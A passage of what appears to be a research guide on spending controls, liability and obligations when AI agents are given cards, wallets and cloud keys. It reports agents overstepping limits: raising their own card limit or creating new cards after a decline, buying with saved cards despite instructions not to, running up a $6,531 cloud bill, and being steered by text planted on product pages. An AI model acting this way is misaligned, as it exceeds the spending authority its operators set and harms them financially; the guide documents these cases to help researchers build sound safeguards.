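- **Anonymity:** investigators may be unable to trace those transactions to a particular agent, or even tell that an agent made them.
- **Automaticity:** a smart contract guarantees payment when someone meets its conditions, which could help an agent recruit people who wouldn't otherwise trust it.

In the paper's main example, an owner tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency however it likes, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Shutting down the agent wouldn't remove the contract, which could keep taking money from victims.

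*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) offers a good counterargument to Marino and Juels, though it was not written as a reply to them. It argues that smart contract wallets can enforce limits that hold even if an attacker takes over the agent. An instruction in a prompt can't do that, and a card limit can't fully do it because of overcapture and force posts. On this view, a well-designed wallet is one of the safer ways to give an agent money.

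Marino and Juels would probably accept much of this, since they also propose limits on funding and spending, as well as wallets that need a human's signature. The disagreement is mostly about whose losses count. A $50 allowance limits what the experimenter can lose, but it wouldn't stop an agent from publishing the pyramid scheme's contract, which might cost only a small fee, and the victims would lose their own money.

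Restricting what the agent can do with its wallet would help more. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some systems limit which smart contract functions an agent may use. A researcher who wants an agent to buy data could permit only stablecoin payments to approved sellers, which would keep the agent from publishing contracts or trading tokens with that wallet.

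An agent might still create a second wallet with no limits, because nobody has to approve a new one. A list of approved recipients on the official wallet prevents the agent from transferring money to the second. But strangers could send money there, and a researcher who monitors only the official wallet could miss those payments.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, argues that a wallet does not make an agent independent, since its operators can still shut down the model or the computers it runs on. In most laboratory experiments, the researcher has this control and can always prevent new payments by the agent itself. But approvals that the agent has already signed and contracts it has published remain in force. Before ending an experiment, the researcher should cancel any approvals and move the remaining money to a new wallet.

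## Card and payment products made for AI agents

Payment companies now sell cards, tokens and signed records designed for AI agents. An ordinary card number can be used to pay any seller for anything the issuer will approve, while these products tie a payment to some combination of amount, seller, time, item and person. An experimenter needs to know who sets those terms, because in several of these products the agent does.

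### Mercury's agent cards and the Privacy.com connector

The simplest product is a virtual card that a business gives its agent. With a Mercury agent card, the agent fetches the card number, expiry date and security code and enters them at checkout. Mercury says the agent can't read the details of the business's other cards.

Only a person can create a Mercury agent card, and customers can't turn that rule off. An agent connected to Mercury's systems can create ordinary virtual cards, but it can't read their numbers. An agent therefore can't both create a card and get the details needed to spend with it.

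The Privacy.com connector for Claude combines these powers. Anthropic lists ten tools for it, and the important ones compare with Mercury's rules as follows:

| Action | Mercury agent card | Privacy.com connector |
|---|---|---|
| Create a card the agent can spend with | Only a person | The agent |
| Read the card number | The agent, for cards a person gave it | The agent |
| Change the spending limit | Only a person | The agent |
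| Unfreeze or unpause the card | Only a person | The agent |

Suppose a researcher connects Claude to a Privacy.com account, gives it a card with a $30 limit and asks it to buy coffee filters. The filters cost $40, so the issuer declines the charge. Claude could raise the limit to $40 and try again, or create a second card. It might treat either step as an ordinary way to finish the task. The researcher's $30 limit would then no longer cap Claude's spending, though any account-wide limit set by Privacy.com would still apply.

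Anthropic also warns that it doesn't control which tools a connector's developer offers and can't verify that they won't change. A researcher who checks the tools only once could therefore miss one added later. It is safer to create the Privacy.com card by hand and give the agent only the card number.

Customers can set a daily, weekly or monthly limit on Mercury's cards, but Mercury lists no total or per-purchase limit, so somebody has to freeze the card when the experiment's budget runs out.

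On Stripe, the protection from a card's limits depends on the agent's permissions. Stripe says customers can loosen the limits when they approve more budget, or remove them for trusted agents. It also suggests using an agent to scan recent transactions and freeze a card after a suspicious one. Stripe's example commands for freezing a card and changing its limit use the same kind of secret key, so an agent that can freeze a card may also be able to change its limit. A monitoring agent should run on a separate computer from the shopping agent and keep its key there.

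Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a connector with stricter defaults. Its general functions let an agent read information about issued cards, but creating cards requires extra access. A person has to confirm refunds and transfers between balances. From December 2026, the connector accepts only a user's sign-in or a key made for agents, and rejects the full-access keys that some customers had been using. These rules cover only the connector, so an agent that finds a full-access key in a file could probably avoid them by calling Stripe directly.

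### Stripe's shared payment tokens

A shared payment token lets one seller charge a buyer's card without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent's side creates the token and sets the seller, the currency, the maximum amount and the expiry time. The seller sees only limited details, such as the card's brand and last four digits, and the agent can revoke the token at any time.

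Stripe's current instructions for online store orders, dated June 25, 2026, use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases that agents make. Each token belongs to one checkout and expires after an hour unless the agent's side chooses another time.

These terms protect the buyer from the seller but offer little protection from the agent. If a store persuades an agent that a $12 box of coffee filters is worth $90, the agent can create a token with a $90 maximum, and the store can charge it. The researcher's limit therefore has to be on the card behind the token. With a card from Stripe's card-issuing service, the researcher can set a $45 total limit, and the $90 charge should fail.

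A card number described as hidden may be hidden only from the seller. In the UCP process, the buyer enters the card details in the agent's application, and Stripe tells the application's server to exchange them for a token. The company running the agent therefore receives the number, but the seller never does. Whether the language model also sees it depends on how that company built the application.

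Before an agent can use these tokens with a UCP seller, the seller has to propose an agreement and the agent's operator has to approve it. This makes the tokens a poor fit for experiments where an agent can shop anywhere. But the list of agreements also works as a merchant restriction, as long as the agent can't approve new agreements.

### Link's wallet for agents

Link is Stripe's consumer wallet, which stores a person's cards and bank accounts. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, announced a version that lets agents request money from it. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a purchase takes four steps:

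1. The agent sends a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters.
2. The user approves or denies it within 30 minutes. Approval requires a passkey, fingerprint or face scan.
3. Link gives the agent a one-time card number, a shared payment token or a token that fills in a Stripe checkout page.
4. The agent pays. If shipping or tax raises the price, the agent has to ask for approval again.

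The agent never sees the user's main card number, and it can't approve its own request. This is a stronger form of the human approval Anthropic used in its office shop, because the agent doesn't receive the means to pay until a person approves the request.

But the agent writes the description the person reads, so if a seller has misled the agent, the request may repeat the seller's claims. Link describes the user's approval as approval of the amount only, and makes the user responsible even if the agent buys a different product. A researcher who approves $45 for coffee filters may have to pay for $45 worth of tea.

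Approval may also become rarer. Hill writes that Stripe plans to let people choose when agents can buy without approval. Visa expects a similar change. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, said that after a thousand approvals an agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*). It makes sense to decide before an experiment whether approval will stay on, since turning it off partway through would change both the risk and what the experiment measures.

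Link limits an agent's spending per purchase, per day and per 30 days, though some users may not have all three limits. Users can't raise their limits, and Hill describes user-set limits as a future feature. A researcher therefore has to enforce a particular budget through the approvals or by limiting the money available to the linked card.

Researchers who publish their agents' transcripts also risk leaking card details. If an agent asks Link to print them for a one-time card, they can end up in the model's context and in the logs. Stripe recommends writing them to a protected file instead. In Stripe's example, a card stays valid for 12 hours after the agent makes the request, so a researcher who shares logs live could expose a card that still works.

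Link's availability also depends on the country. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* lists agent payments for customers in the US and Canada, and Link's own FAQ adds Mexico, Japan and Singapore. Neither lists a European country, so a laboratory in Stockholm would have to use another product.

### Visa's and Mastercard's agent tokens

A network token is a substitute card number that a card network such as Visa issues. Each token that Visa issues for agents works only for one agent buying for one user. The user first confirms an instruction with a passkey, a sign-in secret stored on their device. The agent then requests payment credentials for a particular merchant and amount.

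According to Visa, the system checks the agent's request against the user's instruction, then checks the merchant's charge against the agent's request. Suppose a researcher's instruction allows up to $45 for coffee filters. If the agent requests credentials for $90, the first check should fail. If the agent requests $40 and the store tries to charge $60, the second should fail. Visa holds the instruction, so an error in the agent's memory can't loosen the limit.

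The second comparison depends on recognizing the merchant. The agent and the store's bank supply separate identifiers for the store, and Visa acknowledges that the system needs a way to link them. Merchant names and codes can vary even on ordinary card payments, so a legitimate order might fail at this step.

Few laboratories will connect to Visa's system themselves. Visa requires companies to register their agents, complete security and certification programs, and get Visa's approval before moving from one of its three environments to the next. Connecting to the test environment alone takes about ten business days.

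A researcher is more likely to encounter these tokens in a finished product. Visa announced in June 2026 that ChatGPT users would be able to link their cards and let the chatbot buy from potentially any merchant that takes Visa. Ortutay and Sweet list its protections as spending limits, required approvals and approved merchants. Visa's system also accepts eligible prepaid cards, so a researcher may be able to link an agent token to a prepaid card with a small balance, which would limit spending in addition to the token's own controls.

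Mastercard released a virtual card for agents in September 2026. Cardholders can limit its spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). A separate product, Agent Pay for Machines, lets organizations set spending limits that Mastercard enforces with software.

Stripe can also supply agents with Visa and Mastercard tokens. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes Stripe as saying that an agent can use one such token with many sellers, within the scope of the customer's intent. These tokens are therefore more convenient than shared payment tokens but less restricted. A researcher using one should still set a total spending limit on the underlying card.

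### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a person has authorized an agent to buy and on what terms. The current design has two main types of mandate, one for the order and one for the payment. The first version, from 2025, had an intent mandate and a cart mandate, so older descriptions may not match the current design.

A checkout mandate, the type of mandate that covers the order, can start as open, with the user signing a set of constraints before the agent shops. Agent Payments Protocol's *Checkout Mandate* defines constraints on which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. The mandate closes when the agent settles on a particular order.

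At that point, the store signs the checkout details. The mandate contains a hash of them, which is a short code that changes if the details are altered. If a store agreed to sell one box of filters and later claimed the order was for three, the altered order wouldn't match the hash. The mandate can also carry an expiry time, which an experimenter should set to the end of the experiment or earlier.

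Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a similar system that creates a chain of signed records from the credential provider to the user to the agent. Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent* distinguishes terms that software checks when the agent pays, such as the amount and merchant, from fields that only describe the product, such as its brand and color. If a researcher asks for white filters and the agent buys brown ones, the payment check probably won't stop the purchase. Mastercard has published the specification and, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, designed it to work with other payment networks too.

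The products differ most in whether they restrict what the agent buys:

| Product | Amount | Seller | Item | Person or agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury agent card | Daily, weekly or monthly limit | Any online store that takes Mastercard | No restriction | The agent that holds the card |
| Shared payment token | Maximum set by the agent's side | One seller | One checkout, in UCP orders | The agent's business |
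| Link one-time card | Amount the user approves | Named in the request | Described by the agent | The user who approves |
| Visa agent token | Amount of the purchase | One merchant | Not part of the payment credential | One agent and one user |
| Verifiable Intent | Range the user allows | Approved merchants | Allowed items, with some details only descriptive | The user and the agent |
| AP2 checkout mandate | Total in the signed checkout | Allowed merchants | Allowed items | The user who signs |

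### What an experimenter gains

The narrower products reduce the damage from a stolen credential. If a malicious website copies the laboratory's main card number from an agent, the thief can try it anywhere until somebody cancels the card. A shared payment token that works with only one seller is nearly useless to the thief, and a one-time card stops working after the agent's purchase.

Narrow scope also makes it easier to end an experiment. Disconnecting an agent from Link makes its open spend requests and unused virtual cards expire. Like freezing a card, disconnecting doesn't reverse purchases the issuer has already approved.

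Card records help researchers work out which agent bought what. A researcher can put the agent's name in the notes on a Stripe card, and Stripe includes those notes with each transaction. Mercury logs certain requests for a card's details. If a charge arrives without a matching request, the agent may have saved the number earlier, or someone else may have it.

Records from different companies may not match. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* describes the record that a seller receives with a shared payment token. The record includes details of the agent, but these identify the business behind it, so ten agents running under one laboratory's account could look the same to the store. Fortune describes the general problem that a retailer may recognize the company that provides an agent but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use a different label for the same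 customer. A researcher can reduce this problem by giving each agent its own card and putting the same task number in the agent's log and the card's notes.

### Agents that use saved payment methods

These limits don't apply if an agent pays another way. Many people stay logged in to online stores that have their card details on file. An agent working in the same browser can buy something with the saved card without seeing its number.

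Fortune gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access to a store account that the person gave its application weeks earlier. The store accepts the order because the access token is valid and the instruction not to buy never left the agent's system.

People connect personal agents to their own accounts so that the agents can run errands. Some agents ask before paying. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, presents a purchase for the user's final approval, according to Sataua. But a researcher studying an agent's judgment may want to remove that step, and then the saved card's only protection is its own limit.

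Suppose a graduate student runs an experiment in which an agent has a virtual card with a $50 total limit and uses a browser logged in to the student's account at an online marketplace. When the virtual card runs out, the agent uses the marketplace's one-click button to order $200 worth of supplies on the student's own credit card. The student owes the $200 even though the virtual card's issuer enforced its limit correctly.

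The researcher should therefore give the agent a new browser profile, a new email address and store accounts created for the experiment, with no other saved payment methods. Checking the agent's connected applications is also worthwhile, because Link lets a user connect several agents at once and one from an earlier experiment could still have access.

### Valid signatures on bad purchases

A mandate can show that a person agreed to certain terms and that nobody changed them, but not that the agent made a sensible choice within them.

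Suppose a researcher signs a mandate for one box of coffee filters, up to $45, from any of three stores. One store's product page includes text telling AI agents that cheap filters leak and that only its $44 box is safe. As a result, the agent buys that box instead of a suitable $12 box at another store. The store, item and price all fit the mandate, and every signature is valid.

Models fell for sellers' tricks in Chen and colleagues' simulated marketplace. If a researcher disputes a purchase made this way, the signed record may even help the seller, because it shows that the researcher authorized a purchase of that kind.

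Naming the exact product and price in the mandate would prevent this, but it would also leave the agent with little to decide, which defeats the purpose of an experiment on how agents shop. For such an experiment, the researcher may prefer to keep the maximum price low and accept a few bad purchases.

### JPMorgan's block

Some banks don't want agents to use their customers' cards at all. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, citing security risks (Hong, 2026, *"You don't want rogue agents"*).

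In November, JPMorgan extended its restrictions to shopping by AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal, the bank is blocking agents from shopping with its customers' credit cards when customers have given them the card number. Agents are already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

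Many live agent experiments pay this way. The KTH researchers, for example, put the details of their $5 card in the agents' prompts. If a researcher did the same with a JPMorgan credit card, the bank might decline the purchase no matter how well the agent performed.

Differences between card issuers could distort an experiment's results. Suppose a researcher gives one agent a JPMorgan card and another a Citigroup card, and only the second completes its purchase. The first agent might look less capable even though the only difference was the bank. All the agents in a comparison should use cards from the same issuer.

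An ordinary authorization request doesn't have to identify who typed the card number, so the bank probably relies on other signals to detect agents. It may miss some agents and block some people. A test purchase made by hand may go through even if the bank would block the agent, so the researcher should have the agent itself make a small purchase before the experiment starts.

Link warns that some websites also try to stop automated purchases with CAPTCHAs or other bot detection. Before drawing conclusions about the agent from a failed payment, a researcher should try to find out whether the store, the bank or a spending limit stopped it.

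The simplest solution is a card whose issuer allows agents to use it, such as Mercury's or Stripe's. Stripe can get agents' purchases through with one-time virtual cards, according to PYMNTS, but merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. Some merchants may refuse them. Making the agent look like a human shopper might get a payment past a block, but it would give the bank a reason to rule against the researcher in a later dispute.

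### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

Researchers should expect to pay for most mistakes an agent makes by itself. Mercury compares an agent to an employee and holds the business responsible for what the agent buys on its card. The business can still dispute a charge through the usual process, and Mercury treats theft of the card's details by "a genuine outside party" as ordinary fraud.

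Link asks customers to contact it about duplicate or excessive charges, the merchant about damaged goods, and the agent's provider if the agent chose the wrong product. Contacting the provider may not help a researcher who built the agent.

Regulation Z, a US federal rule that covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50. A charge is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

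The official commentary on Regulation Z covers a similar case involving people. If a cardholder lends a card to a family member or coworker who spends more than agreed, the cardholder owes the money unless they had already told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. Regulation E has a similar rule for debit cards and other electronic payments from consumer accounts. An AI agent isn't legally a person, so courts may not apply these rules to it in the same way. But a researcher who gave an agent a card will have trouble arguing that the agent had no authority to use it. If an agent starts misbehaving, it makes sense to notify the issuer immediately as well as freeze the card.

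Cases involving an attacker are harder. If someone tricks an agent into revealing a card number and then uses it, the charge looks like ordinary theft. But if the attacker persuades the agent to buy a gift card and send the code, the researcher's own agent made the purchase, so the issuer has a much stronger argument for refusing a refund.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorized if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the payment provider. Providers generally have to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to cover up to €50 of losses from a lost, stolen or misused card, or all of the losses if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

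PSD2 also requires payers to take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe, and a bank could argue that a customer who pasted card details into an agent's prompt failed to do so. Under the directive, a record of the card's use isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized a payment, which helps the customer. A signed mandate would be much stronger evidence of authorization for the bank. The EU has been working on a replacement for PSD2, so European researchers should check which rules apply when their experiment begins.

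**Business cards.** A laboratory that uses a business card may have weaker legal protection than a person with a consumer card:

| Rule | Consumer card | Business card |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card, unauthorized use | At most $50 | Also $50, but an organization with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to more |
| US credit card, right to challenge billing errors under Regulation Z | Yes | Generally no |
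| US debit card, Regulation E | Applies | Doesn't apply to business accounts |
| EU, limit on the payer's losses | Applies | The business and provider can agree to drop it |

A business that has fewer legal rights than an individual can still have rights under its contract, including access to the card network's dispute process. The card agreement therefore matters more for a laboratory, and a researcher should read its terms on unauthorized charges before giving an agent a card.

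Visa plans to apply the same basic tests to agents' purchases as to others: whether the consumer intended to buy, and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. Forestell acknowledged a gap when the consumer and merchant both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem." Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases, but this doesn't settle who pays when they still occur.

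Mastercard told Sataua that agent purchases would carry the same protections as other card purchases. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorized purchase, Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone. Even a perfect record may not settle who is responsible. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of an agent that stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date.

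In April 2026, American Express promised to protect cardholders from erroneous purchases by agents registered with the company (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). The company gives payment credentials only to verified agents and checks the cardholder's identity before an agent can use them. A laboratory's own experimental agent wouldn't be covered unless it was registered. Even then, a researcher who deliberately let the agent make mistakes might have difficulty claiming the money back, so the experiment's budget should include the cost of wrong purchases.

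## Debts an agent can incur without using its card

Card and wallet limits control payments. An agent can create an obligation, which is a legal duty to pay somebody or do something for them, without paying anything. The duty usually remains even if a later payment fails.

| Obligation | Example | When the experimenter owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage billed afterwards | The agent rents a cloud server by the hour | As the server runs |
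| Order on invoice | The agent emails a wholesaler for $600 of coffee filters, payable in 30 days | When the wholesaler accepts the order |
| Subscription after a free trial | The agent tries design software that later costs $30 a month | When the paid period starts |
| Promise made by email | The agent offers a designer $200 for a logo | When the designer accepts, if the promise is binding |
| Wages | The agent hires somebody to staff a stall | As the person works |

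A seller may check a card when a trial begins, but a wholesaler that sells on invoice doesn't need a card number. If the seller has one, a limit on the card affects only how easily the seller can collect. A declined charge doesn't cancel the bill, but it gives the experimenter time to question the bill before paying.

### The $6,531.30 cloud bill

In May 2026, somebody gave an AI agent access to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and asked it to index DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practice running internet infrastructure. The main first-hand account is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). On May 9, the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, adding that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories and that its AWS key would expire the following week.

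According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then ran its setup template repeatedly, and each run duplicated the system. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

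After about a day, the operator commented on the agent's request to join the network, "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high and much charges on card." An email to DN42's mailing list about an hour later gave the bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations. Logan Kelly notes on the software vendor Waxell's blog that the original messages either require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive, so outsiders have to rely on Lan Tian's copies. InfoQ reports that AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

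If the operator had given AWS a virtual card with a $100 total limit, the issuer would have declined the $6,531.30 charge. The operator would still have owed the money, because AWS had already run the servers. AWS could then have suspended the account, asked for another card or sent the debt to a collector. AWS reduced this bill by 71%, but an experimenter can't count on a similar reduction.

An ordinary AWS budget alert would probably have come too late as well, because it relies on billing data that can be 24 hours old. Assuming a steady pace of about $272 an hour, the agent would have passed a $100 budget in 22 minutes, and the alert might not have arrived until after the operator had shut the agent down.

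AWS records server launches within minutes, so an alert on launches would have been much faster. A rule that forbids large servers is better still, because the agent's request for one fails. InfoQ recommends running each agent in its own AWS account so that such a rule doesn't affect anyone else's work.

These rules also help when someone steals a key. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers copied access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models, which added $14,000 to its bill in one day. The agency's chatbot needed only a cheap model, but its keys worked with every model. A cloud key should be protected like a card number because anyone who has it can run up charges.

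### Which providers stop usage at a limit

A hard spending stop at the provider limits the debt itself because the provider refuses further use once spending reaches the limit, whereas an alert only sends a message while the charges continue. The table below draws on documentation from AWS, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits*, and Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*.

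| Provider | What happens at a hard limit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Pauses a project and stops its resources | Open to a limited number of customers; others have alerts and delayed budget actions |
| Google Cloud | Blocks new use of one service in one project | Covers four services; other budgets only send alerts |
| OpenAI | Rejects requests from a project or the whole organization | Only sends alerts unless the customer turns on enforcement |
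| Anthropic | Rejects requests until the next month | Standard caps run from $500 to $200,000 a month, so the customer has to set a lower one |
| Mistral | Suspends a workspace's access | No workspace cap by default |

All five limits reset each month, as a card's monthly limit does, so an experiment that crosses into a new month can use the full amount twice.

AWS announced its spend limits on September 16, 2026, according to Willison's *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026). On December 4, *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, by the consultancy Convective, still said that AWS doesn't sell one, which is true in practice for customers outside the limited release. The lowest possible limit is $20, or more if the project already has resources running. AWS deletes a paused project's data after 90 days without action, so researchers should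 copy their logs out promptly.

AWS also has a newer control for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Ross Kelly (*AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, 2026) reports that administrators can set dollar limits for users and groups and block spending when an account reaches its limit. A researcher should test whether the block happens automatically, since an agent can spend a lot overnight, when no administrator is watching.

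Google Cloud's spend caps became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). They cover the Gemini API and Google's platform for building agents, as well as two services that run customers' code. They don't cover ordinary virtual servers, so a cap would not have stopped an agent that rented five large ones.

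A Google customer can also owe more than the cap. The customer still pays for requests already in progress, storage and other resources that keep running, and anything used before the cap takes effect. Google therefore suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. If somebody lifts a cap partway through the month, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

Spending can slightly exceed an OpenAI hard limit before the limit takes effect. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed its hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them on July 22. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer reported that a project had spent $1,800 against a displayed cap of $1,000, and another user replied that OpenAI hadn't enforced hard caps for about a year.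 Whether or not these users were right, a displayed cap is weak evidence that a limit works. A researcher can test it by setting a very low limit and trying to exceed it.

Anthropic lets customers set spending limits for separate workspaces, but a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organization's limit covers all usage, so it is the safer place for an experiment's cap.

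A provider's spending limit, like a card's, can fail if the agent has permission to change it. AWS lets project owners manage spend limits, and the DN42 operator had given the agent full AWS access, so the agent could have raised its own limit. The researcher should keep the owner's login and give the agent one with fewer permissions.

Willison argues that providers should turn on hard caps by default and make customers opt out. Willison expects most customers would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, despite the usual objection that a business doesn't want its website to fail because it exceeded a budget. Experimenters have even less reason to object, since they usually lose only time when a run is interrupted.

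### Rent and wages at Andon Market

Andon Market, the AI agent Luna's shop in San Francisco, has obligations that Luna's company card can't limit. Andon Labs gave Luna a $100,000 budget, but the company holds the lease and employs the staff.

Felix Johnson, the shop's lead, said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover rent and operations for three years. Andon Labs is a separate startup, not an arm of Anthropic as Axios describes it, so it is unclear from Johnson's remark which company would owe the rent if the shop failed.

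Losses could therefore exceed Luna's $100,000 budget. If the rent were $6,000 a month, three years' rent would be $216,000, more than twice the budget. Freezing Luna's card would stop new candle orders, but the landlord and the staff would still expect to be paid.

People at Andon Labs could read the lease and budget for it, but the obligations Luna creates are harder to predict because it handles hiring and vendor relations. One extra employee working 20 hours a week at $25 an hour would cost $26,000 a year before payroll taxes. A local artist, Melissa Ayr, negotiated directly with Luna over which of her pieces the shop would display and on what terms. If an agent in Luna's position guaranteed an artist a minimum payment, a card limit would not block the promise.

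Employing the staff through the company is still better for them, since their wages don't depend on the agent's balance. An experimenter who does the same could let the agent interview and recommend people but have a person approve each job offer, including the hours and pay.

### Powers that cost nothing

An agent can also gain new abilities without spending or owing anything. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that permission to acquire something shouldn't automatically include permission to use it. They give three examples:

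- An agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credentials and can affect outside systems.
- An agent may have one helper program. It signs up under four names and gets four free ones.
- An agent returns a purchase and gets its money back, but the access key that came with the purchase still works.

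A spending limit of $0 would not prevent the second case. The third could mislead a researcher who checks only the card statement, because the purchase and refund cancel out while the agent keeps its access. Free accounts can also lead to debts. A free cloud account may start charging once the agent exceeds the free allowance, and a free email account lets the agent make promises to strangers.

Zhu and Wang propose quarantining whatever a provider returns. Their software works out what the new resource can do, compares that with what the task permits, and counts it together with everything the agent already has. If the resource passes, the agent receives a way to use it but never the raw key, and the software checks again at each use.

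In tests on prepared sequences of events, the software accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, connected to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. The researchers chose the cases themselves, so these results mainly confirm that the software follows its design. The design also depends on every new resource passing through the software, but an agent with a web browser and its own email account could sign up for a service elsewhere.

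A small laboratory could get some of the benefit by controlling the inbox that receives sign-up confirmations. A person would confirm each account, add it to a list, and close it or revoke its keys after a refund or when the experiment ends.

### When an agent's promise binds the experimenter

Suppose an agent emails a wholesaler to order 40 boxes of coffee filters at $15 each, payable in 30 days, and the wholesaler accepts. In the US, the laboratory probably owes the $600 even though the experimenter never saw the message.

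Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract with each other even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms, and a program can also form one with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The program can't owe the money itself, because it isn't a legal person. The official comments on the model law treat it as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

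The harder question is whether the agent's action counts as the experimenter's. An employer is bound by an employee's order if it authorized the order, or if its own conduct gave the seller good reason to think it had. Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to agents built on language models, but the same facts are likely to matter. A company email address, a title such as "purchasing manager" and a history of paid orders would strengthen the wholesaler's claim. The laboratory could do little to defend itself by pointing to a $100 spending limit in the agent's prompt, because the wholesaler never saw it.

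Telling sellers about the limit is much safer. Every email from the agent could state that the sender is an AI system and that no order is valid until a named person confirms it in writing. The laboratory then has to follow its own rule, since paying for several unconfirmed orders would give sellers a reason to ignore the notice.

A contract generally needs definite terms and requires each side to give or promise something, so writing in an email that the shop "may order more next month" shouldn't create a debt. For sales of goods worth $500 or more, most US states also require a signed written record, which can be an email.

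An experimenter can be liable for an agent's false statements as well as its promises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, but a Canadian small-claims tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it was based on careless misinformation rather than a contract, but a shop whose agent misdescribes its refund policy could face a similar claim.

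An absurd price doesn't necessarily cancel a deal either. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a trading platform. The platform reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with the trader who had profited. The court looked at what the trader's programmer had known and found no knowledge of a mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, so a court might reason differently about a language model.

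Courts generally won't enforce a deal for someone who obtained it by fraud or knew that the other side was making a mistake. The newsroom staff who showed Claudius forged board minutes would have struggled to claim a legal right to its free goods. Researchers should keep the agent's full correspondence in case they need to prove that it was tricked.

If a graduate student opens a cloud account in their own name and gives an agent the key, the provider will bill the student, even if the laboratory meant to pay. Universities often allow only certain staff to sign contracts, so the student may also have no authority to commit the university. Before the agent starts emailing sellers, the researcher should settle in writing which institution is liable for its orders and up to what amount.

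## Bad purchases within the limit

An agent can waste money or harm people even when every spending control works as intended. A $45 limit allows a $40 purchase whether it is for coffee filters that a shop needs, filters nobody will use, or fake reviews of the café next door. The cap only limits how much the experimenter can lose on the purchase.

### A test with dishonest sellers

The Agent Money Benchmark (Chen et al., November 2026) measures how well models spend a client's money, using the same 80 payment tasks for each of 12 models. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in real stablecoins through x402, often a cent or less per item.

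In one task, the client asked the agent to value three companies and work out the profit on some bets. The agent had to buy the share prices and company filings for the valuations. It had a budget of 2.4 cents and had to submit an expense report. A program then checked the answer, the payments and the report.

Of the 80 tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation and accounting, and 27 tested buying data on a tight budget. In the other 26, which Chen and colleagues call adversarial, sellers tried to cheat the agent. They might quote more than their listed price, deliver the wrong item, or ask for a second payment for something the agent had already bought.

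| Model | All payment tasks passed (of 80) | Budget tasks passed (of 27) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Estimated waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 27 | 25 | $21.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 27 | 26 | $32.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 27 | 25 | $33.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 27 | 26 | $24.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 27 | 25 | $26.2 |
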